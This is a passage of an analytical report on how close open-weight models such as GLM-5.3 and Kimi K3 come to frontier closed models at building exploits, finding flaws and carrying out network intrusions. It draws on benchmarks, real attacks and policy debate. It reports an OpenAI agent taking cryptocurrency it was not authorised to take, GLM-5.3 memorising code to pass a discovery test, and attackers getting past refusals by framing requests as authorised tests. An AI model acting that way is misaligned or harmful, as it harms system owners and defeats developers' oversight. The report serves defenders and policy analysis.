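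This result and Anthropic's own tests of GLM-5.3 could both be correct, although they seem to conflict. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu* (2026) reports that Flash, the smaller version of GLM-5.3, built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. But the report does not specify the version of Chrome or whether Google had already fixed the flaws. Attacking an old version through known flaws is much easier than attacking the current one through fixes that the model has to find.

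Anthropic's test on Windows is still the best evidence on software without public source code. Epoch AI has not tested open-weight models on such software, although its researchers expect the threat to grow. AI is getting better at turning compiled programs back into readable code, which would remove some of the protection that comes from keeping source code private.

Indirect evidence suggests that GLM-5.3 might be able to build some of the Windows exploits. On another set of exploit-building tests, it came close to Mythos Preview, producing working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts against Mythos Preview's 56, by Anthropic's count. But skills do not always transfer. Opus 4.8 could exploit Firefox's engine but failed on every Windows flaw, so GLM-5.3 would have to be tested on Windows to be sure.

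Ament and colleagues say Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro might do better than GLM-5.3. When they wrote at the end of October, its weights were due in early November and Moonshot's early results looked strong. But Moonshot has said it reduced the model's hacking ability before release, so those results may not reflect what people can do with the published weights. Nobody appears to have published a test of this model on the patch gap either.

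### Attackers who already work from fixes

There is less evidence from real attacks, but criminals have begun to automate this work. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation. Two months later, the group described exploit_agent, an attacker's system it had found on an exposed server.

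The system continuously compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch. When it finds a likely flaw, it writes an exploit and runs it without asking a person. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that this was the first time Google's researchers had seen attackers automate the whole process. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

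The server also held data stolen from victims, so the operator had evidently broken into some systems. Exploits built from patches may not have been responsible, because the same server held tools for guessing passwords. The findings also don't show how capable a model the attacker needed. The system could use several frontier models as well as models running on the attacker's own machines, and a frontier model may have done the difficult parts.

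Google's researchers think attackers may find it more efficient to use AI to exploit n-days than to search for zero-days, because a patch gives the model a limited amount of code to examine. If so, attackers have an incentive to develop this capability before the harder one of finding zero-days. They can also try using AI on n-days in web applications, where a single exploit is sometimes enough and there is no browser sandbox to escape.

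The attacks on PaperCut, which makes printer management software, show how little time such attacks can leave defenders. Attackers used two flaws in PaperCut servers as zero-days in late August 2026. Within a day of disclosure, security researchers had used language models to generate working exploits. A campaign that hit hundreds of organisations followed four days after disclosure, and the security company GreyNoise believes the attackers relied on language models to build their exploits. They gained administrator control in one victim's network within minutes.

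Four days is much less than the three months organisations typically take to patch a flaw that attackers are exploiting. But PaperCut is an imperfect test of the threshold. Attackers had exploited the flaws before disclosure, so someone had a working exploit without the fix. Riley also does not identify the models that the researchers or the later attackers used.

### Which attackers can use the patch gap

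For Firefox, an open-weight model was good enough in September and October 2026 for a small team that knew how to set it up and could afford a long series of experiments. This comes close to the kind of test needed for a claim about sufficiency, because the target was the current browser with its protections on, the researchers give the cost and time, and the attack worked against every version they tried. However, they don't measure the operator's skill.

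Ament and colleagues designed their test to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. That description fits what the model received during each attack better than it fits the people who prepared the test. Beginners might succeed if they could copy a working setup, but nobody has tested whether they could build one. Whether they could succeed against Firefox after 27 October is also unknown, because the unpublished flaw no longer works.

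Server software and web applications are probably easier targets when they lack a browser's layered defenses. The speed of the PaperCut exploits and the existence of exploit_agent suggest that skilled attackers can already use AI to get from disclosure or a patch to an attack in days. It is less certain that an open-weight model is enough on its own. In tests on published web flaws, open models built exploits from a description, but starting from a code change is harder, and the real cases don't show how much open models contributed compared with closed ones.

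KIberblick reports that Epoch AI's researchers are particularly worried about routers and phones, where updates can take weeks or months. Xiao and colleagues have the same concern about medical devices and industrial equipment. Slow patching gives an attacker more time and more attempts, so a slower or less reliable model may be enough, but the extra time does not help a model that cannot build the exploit at all. Neither study tested these devices, and some may be hard for attackers to examine because the manufacturer keeps the code private.

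Only Mythos Preview has publicly shown the ability needed for the Windows kernel, and only for some flaws. Defenders may still have a head start there, but GLM-5.3's results make it unwise to rely on it. Epoch AI's experiment gives some reason to think defenders still had a head start on a fully updated Chrome in October.

On Firefox, the head start lasted less than five months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. After that, people could download a good enough model. An earlier open-weight model may also have been good enough, which would make the head start even shorter, but no published test shows that.

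Five months is also roughly how long open-weight models took to approach Mythos Preview's general hacking ability. This evidence therefore gives only limited support to the idea that models can turn published fixes into exploits well before they match Mythos Preview. The open model that passed the Firefox test was already close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, and it passed partly by finding a new flaw. Giving GLM-5.2 or another clearly weaker model the same browser, fixes and 48 hours would be a more revealing test.

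## Finding new flaws and carrying out long intrusions

GLM-5.3 broke into Firefox partly by finding an unpublished flaw. An attacker who could do this regularly would not need to study patches, and the target could not protect itself by installing updates faster. But the attacker would still have to turn each flaw into an exploit. A gang that wants a company's files usually also has to move from the first machine to many others.

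Finding new flaws and carrying out long intrusions take different skills, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other. In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The model could not build a complete exploit for any of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, but in one of ten attempts it completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network.

### Finding flaws that nobody has reported

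The most striking figure in Z.ai's August announcement of GLM-5.3 was its score on CyberGym, a benchmark built from known flaws in open-source software. The Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen give Z.ai's figures as 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* adds 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. CyberGym does not measure the discovery of new flaws, so these scores do not show that defenders lost their head start in discovery when Z.ai released the weights.

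CyberGym measures a difficult but narrower ability, reproducing flaws that someone has already found. In its standard test, a model receives a program's source code and a rough description of a flaw, and must write a proof of concept that triggers it. Cheng and colleagues call CyberGym a "vulnerability-reproduction benchmark".

A search for zero-days starts without either piece of information. CyberGym also looked for new flaws, and Cornelißen reports that this search produced 759 crashes. People checked the crashes by hand and found nine zero-days, about one for every 84 crashes.

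Z.ai said its GLM-5.3 model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, including operating systems and browser engines, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). The company rated 1,097 of them medium-to-high severity, and some were about 40 years old. Even if only a tenth were real and useful, an attacker would have plenty to work with. But this is Z.ai's own count, and a reported flaw is weak evidence until the software's maintainers confirm it.

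Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, letting it practise in controlled environments. Anthropic, by contrast, says Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general improvements. A developer that concentrates on one skill may catch up on that skill first, which could explain why GLM-5.3 does so well on CyberGym but less well elsewhere.

The security company Irregular found a problem with another way of measuring discovery, which is to plant flaws in open-source programs and have a model look for them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when Irregular tested GLM-5.3 this way, code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can find a planted flaw by noticing what has changed. This doesn't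 work on a real zero-day, because the original program contains the flaw too.

In some of those runs the model had already found the flaw and used its memory only as support, so it might have succeeded anyway. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so their discovery scores may also be too high. For now, the Firefox experiment is better evidence that GLM-5.3 can find zero-days. The flaw it found there was real, and the browser's developers had spent months searching their code with stronger models.

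Epoch AI reports that Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers at finding flaws, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. These reports show that frontier models are good enough to find flaws, but they do not show that weaker models would have failed.

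### Whether small models could have found the same flaws

The security company Aisle argued in April that much weaker models could do a large part of this work. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes how the company isolated the code relevant to flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight models spotted the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

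The models' results differed sharply on a subtler flaw, which had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. The open-weight GPT-OSS-120b explained it fully. Another open model, Qwen3 32B, rated the code as robust, although it had correctly judged the severity of the FreeBSD flaw. Fort calls this uneven ability "jagged" and thinks no single model is best at security.

The main objection is that Aisle had done the searching for the models. Recognising a flaw in a selected function is much easier than finding it in a project with hundreds of thousands of files, and Fort accepts that Aisle did not test the harder task. Aisle also told the models that the FreeBSD function handled data from the network, and Fort thinks the prompt probably encouraged them to look for vulnerabilities.

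A reader, Chase Brower, then gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD function, and it reported a vulnerability there too. Aisle followed up by running each of six models three times on the old code and three times on the repaired code. All six found the flaw in the old code every time. Only GPT-OSS-120b labelled the repaired code safe every time, and three of the others labelled it vulnerable every time.

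False alarms like these matter more in a whole project because nearly all of its code is safe. Suppose a share π of functions contain a flaw, and a model flags a share s of the flawed functions and a share f of the safe ones. The proportion of its reports that are genuine is

sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π)).

If a program has 10,000 functions and ten are flawed, a model that catches all ten but also flags a tenth of the safe functions will produce 1,009 reports, only about 1% of them genuine. Most of the models in Aisle's test raised false alarms far more often than that, though a function that used to contain a flaw is probably harder to judge than ordinary code.

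Fort answers that the system around the model should choose the code and check the results. Cheap models can then examine everything, whereas someone with one expensive model has to guess where to look. Aisle's record supports this. Since mid-2025, its system has found more than 180 externally validated flaws in over 30 projects, including all 12 flaws fixed in one release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that by June the company claimed its system was outperforming Mythos in several tests.

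Aisle sells this system, so it benefits if people believe the model matters less than the rest of the system. The system has also used many models, including Anthropic's. Its record is therefore good evidence that defenders did not need Mythos Preview to find serious flaws, but weaker evidence that an attacker with a small open model could find them.

But an attacker can tolerate more false alarms than Aisle can. Maintainers will stop reading Aisle's reports if most are wrong, whereas an attacker needs only one good flaw and can discard the rest. For flaws that crash a program, the attacker can have a model write a proof of concept for each suspected flaw and discard any flaw whose proof of concept fails. Models with high CyberGym scores are good at writing proofs of concept, so the benchmark is relevant to discovery even though it doesn't test the search for flaws.

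### Turning a new flaw into an exploit

Fort gives Mythos Preview more credit for building exploits. Its FreeBSD exploit was too big for the space the flaw made available, and Aisle described this problem to the small models. They suggested several workarounds, which Aisle did not test, but none of the models came up with Mythos Preview's solution. Fort thinks this kind of inventiveness sets Mythos Preview apart, though giving the small models tools would probably narrow the gap.

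ExploitBench, developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, tests this skill on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each of 41 flaws, the model receives a vulnerable copy of the engine and the fix, so it does not have to find the flaw itself. A program then checks which of 16 capabilities the model has achieved, from triggering the flaw up to running any code the attacker wants inside the engine. To get that far, the model has to escape a sandbox that isolates the memory a web page can use. The checks for the hardest capabilities run several times with the memory arranged differently each time, so an exploit that works with only one arrangement fails.

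Models get credit for partial progress, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that a model exploited half the flaws. Kimi K3 scored 32% in the joint UK and US test without completing a single exploit, so its partial progress would have been of little use to an attacker who wanted to take over a browser. The most capable models completed 20 of the 41 exploits on average.

Cheng and colleagues found in May that the hardest part for most models was escaping the sandbox. All the models they tested could trigger the flaws, and those from Opus 4.6 onwards made some progress inside the sandbox, but only Mythos Preview could reliably escape. It completed exploits for 21 of the 41 flaws, while the other models tested completed none. On the public leaderboard, one other model had completed exploits for two, using its developer's own harness.

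In spring 2026, this class of attack required capability very close to the frontier. A model slightly weaker than Mythos Preview could complete much of an attack without producing anything the attacker could use.

Other targets require less capability. ExploitGym, a related benchmark, covers 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many open-source projects, and normally runs with some protections switched off. Given a proof of concept and two hours for each flaw, Mythos Preview exploited 157 in the intended way and Opus 4.6, an older model, exploited 15. An attacker who could choose the target might still have found Opus 4.6 useful.

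The difference mattered even less for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. In a simulation using 12 contracts that criminals had attacked, models had to both find and exploit the flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took $35 million. The next best model took about $20 million, which would still be enough for most criminals.

### GLM-5.3 and the exploit threshold

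Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is a later and stronger model than Mythos Preview, the original restricted model that Anthropic gave defenders in April. CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57%. If Z.ai's and CAISI's test conditions were similar enough to compare, GLM-5.3 was only about three points behind Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's own test gave a similar result. Fasano and colleagues got working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts with GLM-5.3 (12%) and 56 of 410 with Mythos Preview (14%). If the attempts were independent, two equally good models would often differ by more than six successes, so the test can't show that Mythos Preview is better.

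A 12% success rate is enough for an attacker who can test exploits privately. At that rate, a working exploit takes about eight attempts on average, and the target sees none of the failures. The 12% is an average across flaws, so a model may succeed often on some and never on others.

Z.ai and Anthropic both had reasons to rate GLM-5.3 highly, because Z.ai was promoting it and Anthropic had predicted that models like Mythos Preview would soon spread. But government evaluators also found a large improvement. In its 17 September assessment, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI safety institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

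Barry combines many kinds of test and estimates that GLM-5.3 is still six to seven months behind the best closed models. This is consistent with near-parity in exploit building, because the best closed models had improved since April and GLM-5.3 may be weaker at other skills.

### Getting through a whole network

Once inside a company, an intruder has to work out what is on the network, find passwords or further flaws, move to other machines and reach the data. A mistake at any stage can end the attack. If a model has a chance s of eventually getting past each step, and there are n steps, its chance of finishing is

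sⁿ.

If an intrusion takes 32 steps, as in The Last Ones, a model that gets past each step 90% of the time finishes only 3% of its attempts. At 98% per step, it finishes 52%. Real steps are not equally hard, but the arithmetic shows why a modest improvement at each step can turn a model that almost never finishes into one that often does.

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range The Last Ones. AISI later tested a newer version of the model, which finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved Cooling Tower before.

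By July an open model, Kimi K3, could occasionally do the same. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models, but it completed one of its ten attempts less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anything from 1 in 50 to 1 in 3. If it is 1 in 10, an attacker would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. Making one attempt against each of 22 small companies may be affordable, but making all 22 against one company may be less practical if it notices the first few failures.

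Irregular gave GLM-5.3 a different and apparently harder set of tests: 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which a model has to choose a route, coordinate steps that depend on each other and recover when something fails. Irregular used the weights as Z.ai had released them, and the model refused none of the tasks. GLM-5.3 completed three scenarios at least once, which Irregular called its strongest result for an open-weight model. The model used one compromised application to reach internal services, coordinated work across several machines and repaired its own scripts.

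The model never finished ten of the scenarios. It finished the other three at least once, but that is a low standard, since an intruder may get only one chance at a real network. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models.

Irregular first saw closed models make the same kind of progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. This suggests that open models are further behind on long intrusions than on exploit building, although Irregular's comparison doesn't give an exact lag.

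Many of these tests, including the ranges in AISI's July comparison, also have no defenders trying to stop the intruder. Suppose each of 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting a security team that then shut the intruder out. The model that gets past each step 98% of the time would finish 10% of its attempts instead of 52%. A stealthier model might do better, but these ranges don't measure stealth.

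### A harder network and a stronger frontier

Closed frontier models have since moved well beyond The Last Ones. On 1 December, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten a network with stronger security controls and no planted way through. The network imitates the systems of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps over five months and expected it to remain unbeaten for much longer.

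According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the results were as follows.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The five hours in the title refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. Both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. A model that can do this depends less on known weaknesses, so following standard security advice may no longer be enough to keep it out.

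Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several limits of AISI's test. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no passwords. The network had automated security controls but no team watching and responding, and it was smaller than most companies' networks. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so customers would not get the same performance.

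AISI plans to test other developers' models on Zero Energy, but it has no result for GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 would probably fail, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and Axios reports that GLM-5.3 scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench. But AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, and an attacker who has GLM-5.3's weights can keep trying both.

### How close these thresholds are to parity

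An open model had to come close to Mythos Preview before it was much use for building exploits against a well-protected browser. Kimi K3 completed none in July, and GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, completed about as many as Mythos Preview. Anyone who tracked parity with Mythos Preview, the April model, would have correctly dated the end of this head start, which lasted a little under five months. This case corresponds to the attack with a threshold of 100 in the invented example of four attack classes.

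The threshold for finding new flaws is lower, at least for skilled people with a good harness. Aisle was finding serious flaws months before Mythos Preview existed, so restricting that model can't have given defenders a head start on all discovery. It may have given them a head start on the subtlest flaws, or over attackers who couldn't build a system like Aisle's. GLM-5.3 seems to have ended much of that advantage too, though there is some doubt about how well it searches for new flaws, because the tests depend on known or planted ones.

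Whether a model is good enough for a long intrusion depends on the network. Kimi K3's single success suggests that, about a month before GLM-5.3 appeared, an open model was already good enough for a patient attacker targeting a small, weakly defended company, though it was still clearly less capable than the best closed models. In this case, open models became good enough only slightly before they matched the closed frontier. An attacker who has to succeed on the first attempt would need a more reliable model.

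No one has publicly shown an open-weight model getting through a hardened network like Zero Energy. Parity with Mythos Preview is the wrong measure for that attack, since GPT-5.6 Sol outscored GLM-5.3 on exploits and still failed to get through. The attack may require Astra-level ability, in which case defenders' head start on such networks began only recently. No one has yet shown that even Astra can get through while a security team is trying to remove it.

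## Why a capable model may not lead to more attacks

The fourth premise of the sufficiency argument is that attackers will use an open-weight model once it is good enough for an attack. If they can't set the model up or make money from what it does, defenders may notice little change. By December 2026, three months after GLM-5.3's weights became available, AI-assisted break-ins had become more common, but nothing had matched the worst warnings from April.

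### What an attacker needs besides a capable model

Computing power is one obstacle, because GLM-5.2 is too large for an ordinary home computer. Saxe says it can run on eight H200s, chips that NVIDIA makes for data centres, and that compressed versions will need less hardware. A criminal can rent the chips, but then has to trust the rental company or hide from it. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says open models can be as capable as closed ones and cheaper, but "potentially more difficult to set up" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*).

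The attacker also needs a harness. Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that a modern model depends on tools and infrastructure as well as weights, so someone who downloads the weights gets only part of the system. This obstacle has since shrunk because Cairn, a free harness, has already helped attackers break into many companies. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox work, which suggests that the obstacle remains for harder targets.

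Choosing targets takes judgment. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes an attacker who, according to the security company Dream, used PHP2Shell against firewalls. The attacker cut a list of about 19,000 firewalls on the open internet to about 5,000, then kept only those in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. After checking which ones the exploit would work on, the attacker had 240 targets and broke into 24. Only two of those were interesting enough for a more thorough attack. A model could have helped at every stage, but someone had to decide which two firewalls justified the extra effort.

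Intruders also have to avoid detection long enough to get what they came for. The ransomware operators whose records SOCRadar found on an open server had mixed results against large companies' intrusion-detection software, according to The Hacker News. In October an AI agent attacked OpenCode, an AI coding platform, so persistently that the company's founder was posting about it within 48 hours. The attackers still got into the accounts of 1.4% of users and spent their money, in some cases as much as $1,700, so an easily noticed attack can be profitable if it is quick.

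Many break-ins don't make money. The most active hacker using Cairn spent about $5,000 on AI models, or roughly $50 per successful break-in. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, could not establish how much data the hacker took. One victim, the appliance maker SharkNinja, said the site held only product support information. By contrast, the security company Gambit found that AI-driven attacks it documented in September led to the theft from 25 companies of at least 600,000 credit card records, which criminals can sell.

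In the formula for when an attack pays, a model that builds exploits reduces only the cost of the exploit. The campaign in the earlier example compromises 100 machines and costs $3,000 apart from the exploit. If each machine were worth $20 instead of $100, the attacker would take in $2,000 and lose money even if the exploit were free.

The ransomware operators' records suggest that skilled criminals already have more exploits than they use. Of the seven flaws the records cover, the operators were exploiting three and had prepared to attack through a fourth, with no confirmed success. They had developed or at least looked into exploits for the other three. Another exploit would probably have helped them less than a better way to evade their victims' detection software.

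### Saxe's argument about monitoring

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, thinks the need for secrecy was holding attackers back. He made this case in a June 2026 essay, about a week after Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Until that release, he argues, an attacker who wanted a capable agent had to use a closed model, which meant opening fake accounts and phrasing requests so that the model would help. Even if that worked, the developer kept a record that could expose the attacker's methods, goals and targets if anyone later discovered the attack. Saxe compares this to "hiding in a panopticon", a prison in which a guard can watch any inmate at any time.

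He considers GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model widely accepted as able to keep working through long tasks, as Claude Code had done since late 2025. An attacker could run it privately and train it to carry out any request. Anthropic's researchers found GLM-5.3's safeguards easy to bypass, so that model was no harder to misuse.

If Saxe is right, a weaker model that nobody monitors can be more dangerous than a stronger one that its developer monitors. He therefore thought the US government had its priorities backwards in June, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its strongest models. Those models ran on private servers where Anthropic's staff looked for misuse around the clock, while GLM-5.2 was free to download.

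An attacker choosing between the two kinds of model has to weigh a better chance of success against a greater risk of exposure. Let a be the chance that an attack succeeds with the closed model, b the chance with the open one, and V the value of a success. Let r be the additional chance that the developer's records expose the attacker, and L the loss if that happens. If the two models cost the same to run, the attacker does better with the closed one when

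(a − b) × V > r × L.

Suppose a successful attack is worth $50,000, and attacks succeed 60% of the time with the closed model and 40% with the open one. The closed model is then worth an extra $10,000 per attack on average. If using it carries a 5% chance of exposure, an attacker who would lose $300,000 if exposed has an expected loss of $15,000 and is better off with the weaker open model. An attacker who would lose only $100,000 has an expected loss of $5,000 and would choose the closed one.

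These numbers are invented, but real attackers differ in the same way. A spy agency could lose years of work if an American company learned its targets. A criminal in a country that won't extradite him may lose only an account, which he can replace. Saxe's argument is therefore much stronger for spies and careful professionals than for the average thief.

### Attackers who used monitored models anyway

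Many attackers have evidently not been deterred. The hacker who broke into at least 14 companies used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and the FortiGate attacker used Claude as well as DeepSeek. Saxe could reply that both attacks came before GLM-5.2, when attackers had no good alternative.

But attackers kept using monitored services after June. In August, Gambit found that Russian-speaking extortionists had used the AI coding tool Cursor to break into seven organisations. The ransomware operators in SOCRadar's records exchanged 8,257 messages with their agents over 133 sessions, all through a commercial service. When a model refused, they passed the request off as an authorised security test. The most active Cairn hacker appears to have used DeepSeek's models together with Claude Code.

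Researchers learned about most of these attackers through a server or control panel that the attackers had left open to the internet. People that careless were probably not worried about Anthropic's logs.

However, this sample is biased, because researchers are least likely to find an attacker who runs GLM-5.3 on private hardware and secures the server properly. Developers' own reports have a similar bias, because Anthropic and OpenAI can see misuse of their own models but not of a downloaded one. The known cases show that monitoring doesn't deter everyone, but not how many attackers it did deter or how many have since moved to private models.

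Saxe also expected criminals to start selling one another access to open models and harnesses, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. He predicted that attackers would discover the power of coding agents, as programmers had, probably before the end of 2026. Judging by the Cairn attacks, this second prediction has largely come true. The first has some support, because the main operator in SOCRadar's records supplied infrastructure to several ransomware partners, but that operator was still renting models from a commercial service.

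A reader who commented on Saxe's essay was surprised that criminals had not made more use of DeepSeek's V4 models, which seemed powerful enough. The reader guessed that big models are hard to deploy and that companies offering to run them may monitor their customers. If so, attackers lack a service that will run a model for them without monitoring them. A reliable one could lead to more attacks even if the models did not improve.

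### Lambert's claim about GLM-5.3

Lambert claimed that the world could have coped if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He based this on the first month or so after GLM-5.3's release, because he regarded the two models as equally capable. He thought a leak would clearly have increased the number of incidents, but only by accelerating existing trends.

Lambert was responding to two strongly worded warnings about Mythos Preview. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, had said in April that the model would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had written that it would give attackers zero-day exploits for essentially all the world's software. Lambert found Mowshowitz's warning more reasonable, but noted that the chaos Mowshowitz expected had so far affected only people who run large digital products.

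He reconsidered on 30 October, after the wave of disclosures that people were calling Black October. He stood by most of the argument but said he was nervous about it and was not a security expert. He now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works with software. He cited Epoch AI's attack on Firefox as a reason for calm, because even with a working exploit, a criminal has to set up a malicious web page and get people to visit it.

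One problem with using GLM-5.3 to judge what a leak in April would have done is that defenders had a head start on it. Z.ai released the weights nearly five months after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Glasswing's partners, who had found thousands of flaws by then. Attackers with the same capability in April would have found far more of those flaws unfixed.

A month is also too short for some kinds of harm to become visible. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the median espionage intrusion went unnoticed for 122 days. If a spy had used GLM-5.3 to break into a company on the day the model's weights came out, a victim that took the median time to notice would discover the intrusion on 28 December. Ransomware victims, by contrast, usually learn of an attack within days or weeks. Lambert's observation is therefore decent evidence that GLM-5.3 did not immediately cause a surge in ransomware, but it provides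 almost no evidence about spying.

### What happened in Black October

The events of Black October had different causes. *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (Lake, 2026) reports that some involved hackers using AI tools and others were human error. In one case listed in *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026), someone posted Linux vulnerabilities in the wrong group chat. In other cases, AI developers' own agents did things nobody had authorised. For example, an OpenAI research agent took test cryptocurrency from a wallet it didn't own. Those agents ran on closed models, so their actions are not evidence of whether attackers will use open ones.

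PHP2Shell received the most attention. PHP's maintainers had known about one of the two flaws since an audit in 2024, but nobody could work out how to exploit it, and the maintainers had bigger concerns. In 2026 two security companies built working exploits with the help of closed frontier models. Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz, which belongs to Google, used Gemini 4 Argon. Both companies were trying to get the flaw fixed.

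A series of leaks then spoiled the plan to release the fix quietly. On 20 October someone posted the flaws' identifiers and the planned disclosure date on a forum. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that PHP announced an emergency release for the next day, a day earlier than planned. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, also blamed Calif for letting out a video of the exploit and another company, Chainguard, for publishing fixes six hours early.

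Attackers tried to exploit the flaws on an enormous scale, but almost every attempt failed. The table lists the events in order, including one intrusion that nobody reported until days later.

| Date in October | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 | Amazon's sensors record the first attempts |
| 20 | News of the flaws leaks |
| 21 | PHP releases patches; CISA has seen no exploitation |
| 22 | Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan say no attempt has worked |
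| 23–24 | An attacker breaks into most of the 24 firewalls that Dream later identifies |
| 26 | CISA lists the flaws as exploited and gives federal agencies three days to patch |
| 28 | GreyNoise records its first confirmed success |
| 29 | Greig reports Dream's findings |

By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit the PHP bug PHP2Shell, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). The BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency. On 23 October, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) quoted experts who thought most of the published proofs of concept worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. By then the security company Sophos had withdrawn a report of a successful attack.

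The AI company Perplexity detected the first confirmed success on a honeypot, a machine set up as bait. Jones (2026) reports in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* that the attacker ran code on the machine. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports that the company's sensors recorded 209,276 attempts to exploit the flaws between 21 and 28 October, but only two confirmed successes, both by the same attacker. There had been at least six successes by the time Greig reported on them.

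Dream's investigation describes the most serious known attack. The attacker combined a private PHP2Shell exploit, written for one company's firewalls, with a Linux flaw to take complete control of them. On 22 of the 24 firewalls, the attacker left only a way to get back in later. The attacker obtained passwords, private keys and details of the internal network from the other two, which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. CISA declined to comment on the report.

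This is also the only PHP2Shell attack with publicly reported signs of open-weight AI. Dream found that the attacker had used DeepSeek and Kimi, whose developers publish most of their models' weights, and had installed Claude Code. But Dream mainly cited this as evidence that the attacker was Chinese. The published account doesn't establish which model, if any, wrote the exploit, or whether the attacker ran the models privately. The attacker was evidently quite skilled, so the case is weak evidence that an open model was good enough for this attack.

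In October, GitLab, a platform on which companies store and manage their code, patched two flaws with the maximum severity score of 10 out of 10. The second was present in versions going back 12 years, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update* (2026) warned that organisations which had installed the 12 October fixes needed to update again.

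Someone tried to use a flaw of this severity against the Alpine Linux project's GitLab server, and the project rebuilt the server. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) adds that updating GitLab had not been enough to protect the server, because the flaw was in its copy of the programming language Ruby.

Attackers had been quicker with two earlier GitLab flaws. They exploited one in August soon after its disclosure (Arghire, 2026, *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure*). In September they began exploiting another, which let anyone read files on the server without logging in, a day after its disclosure (Arghire, 2026, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*). Speed alone doesn't prove that they used AI, since attackers sometimes exploited flaws within hours of a patch in 2018 and 2019.

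### Attacks with AI since June

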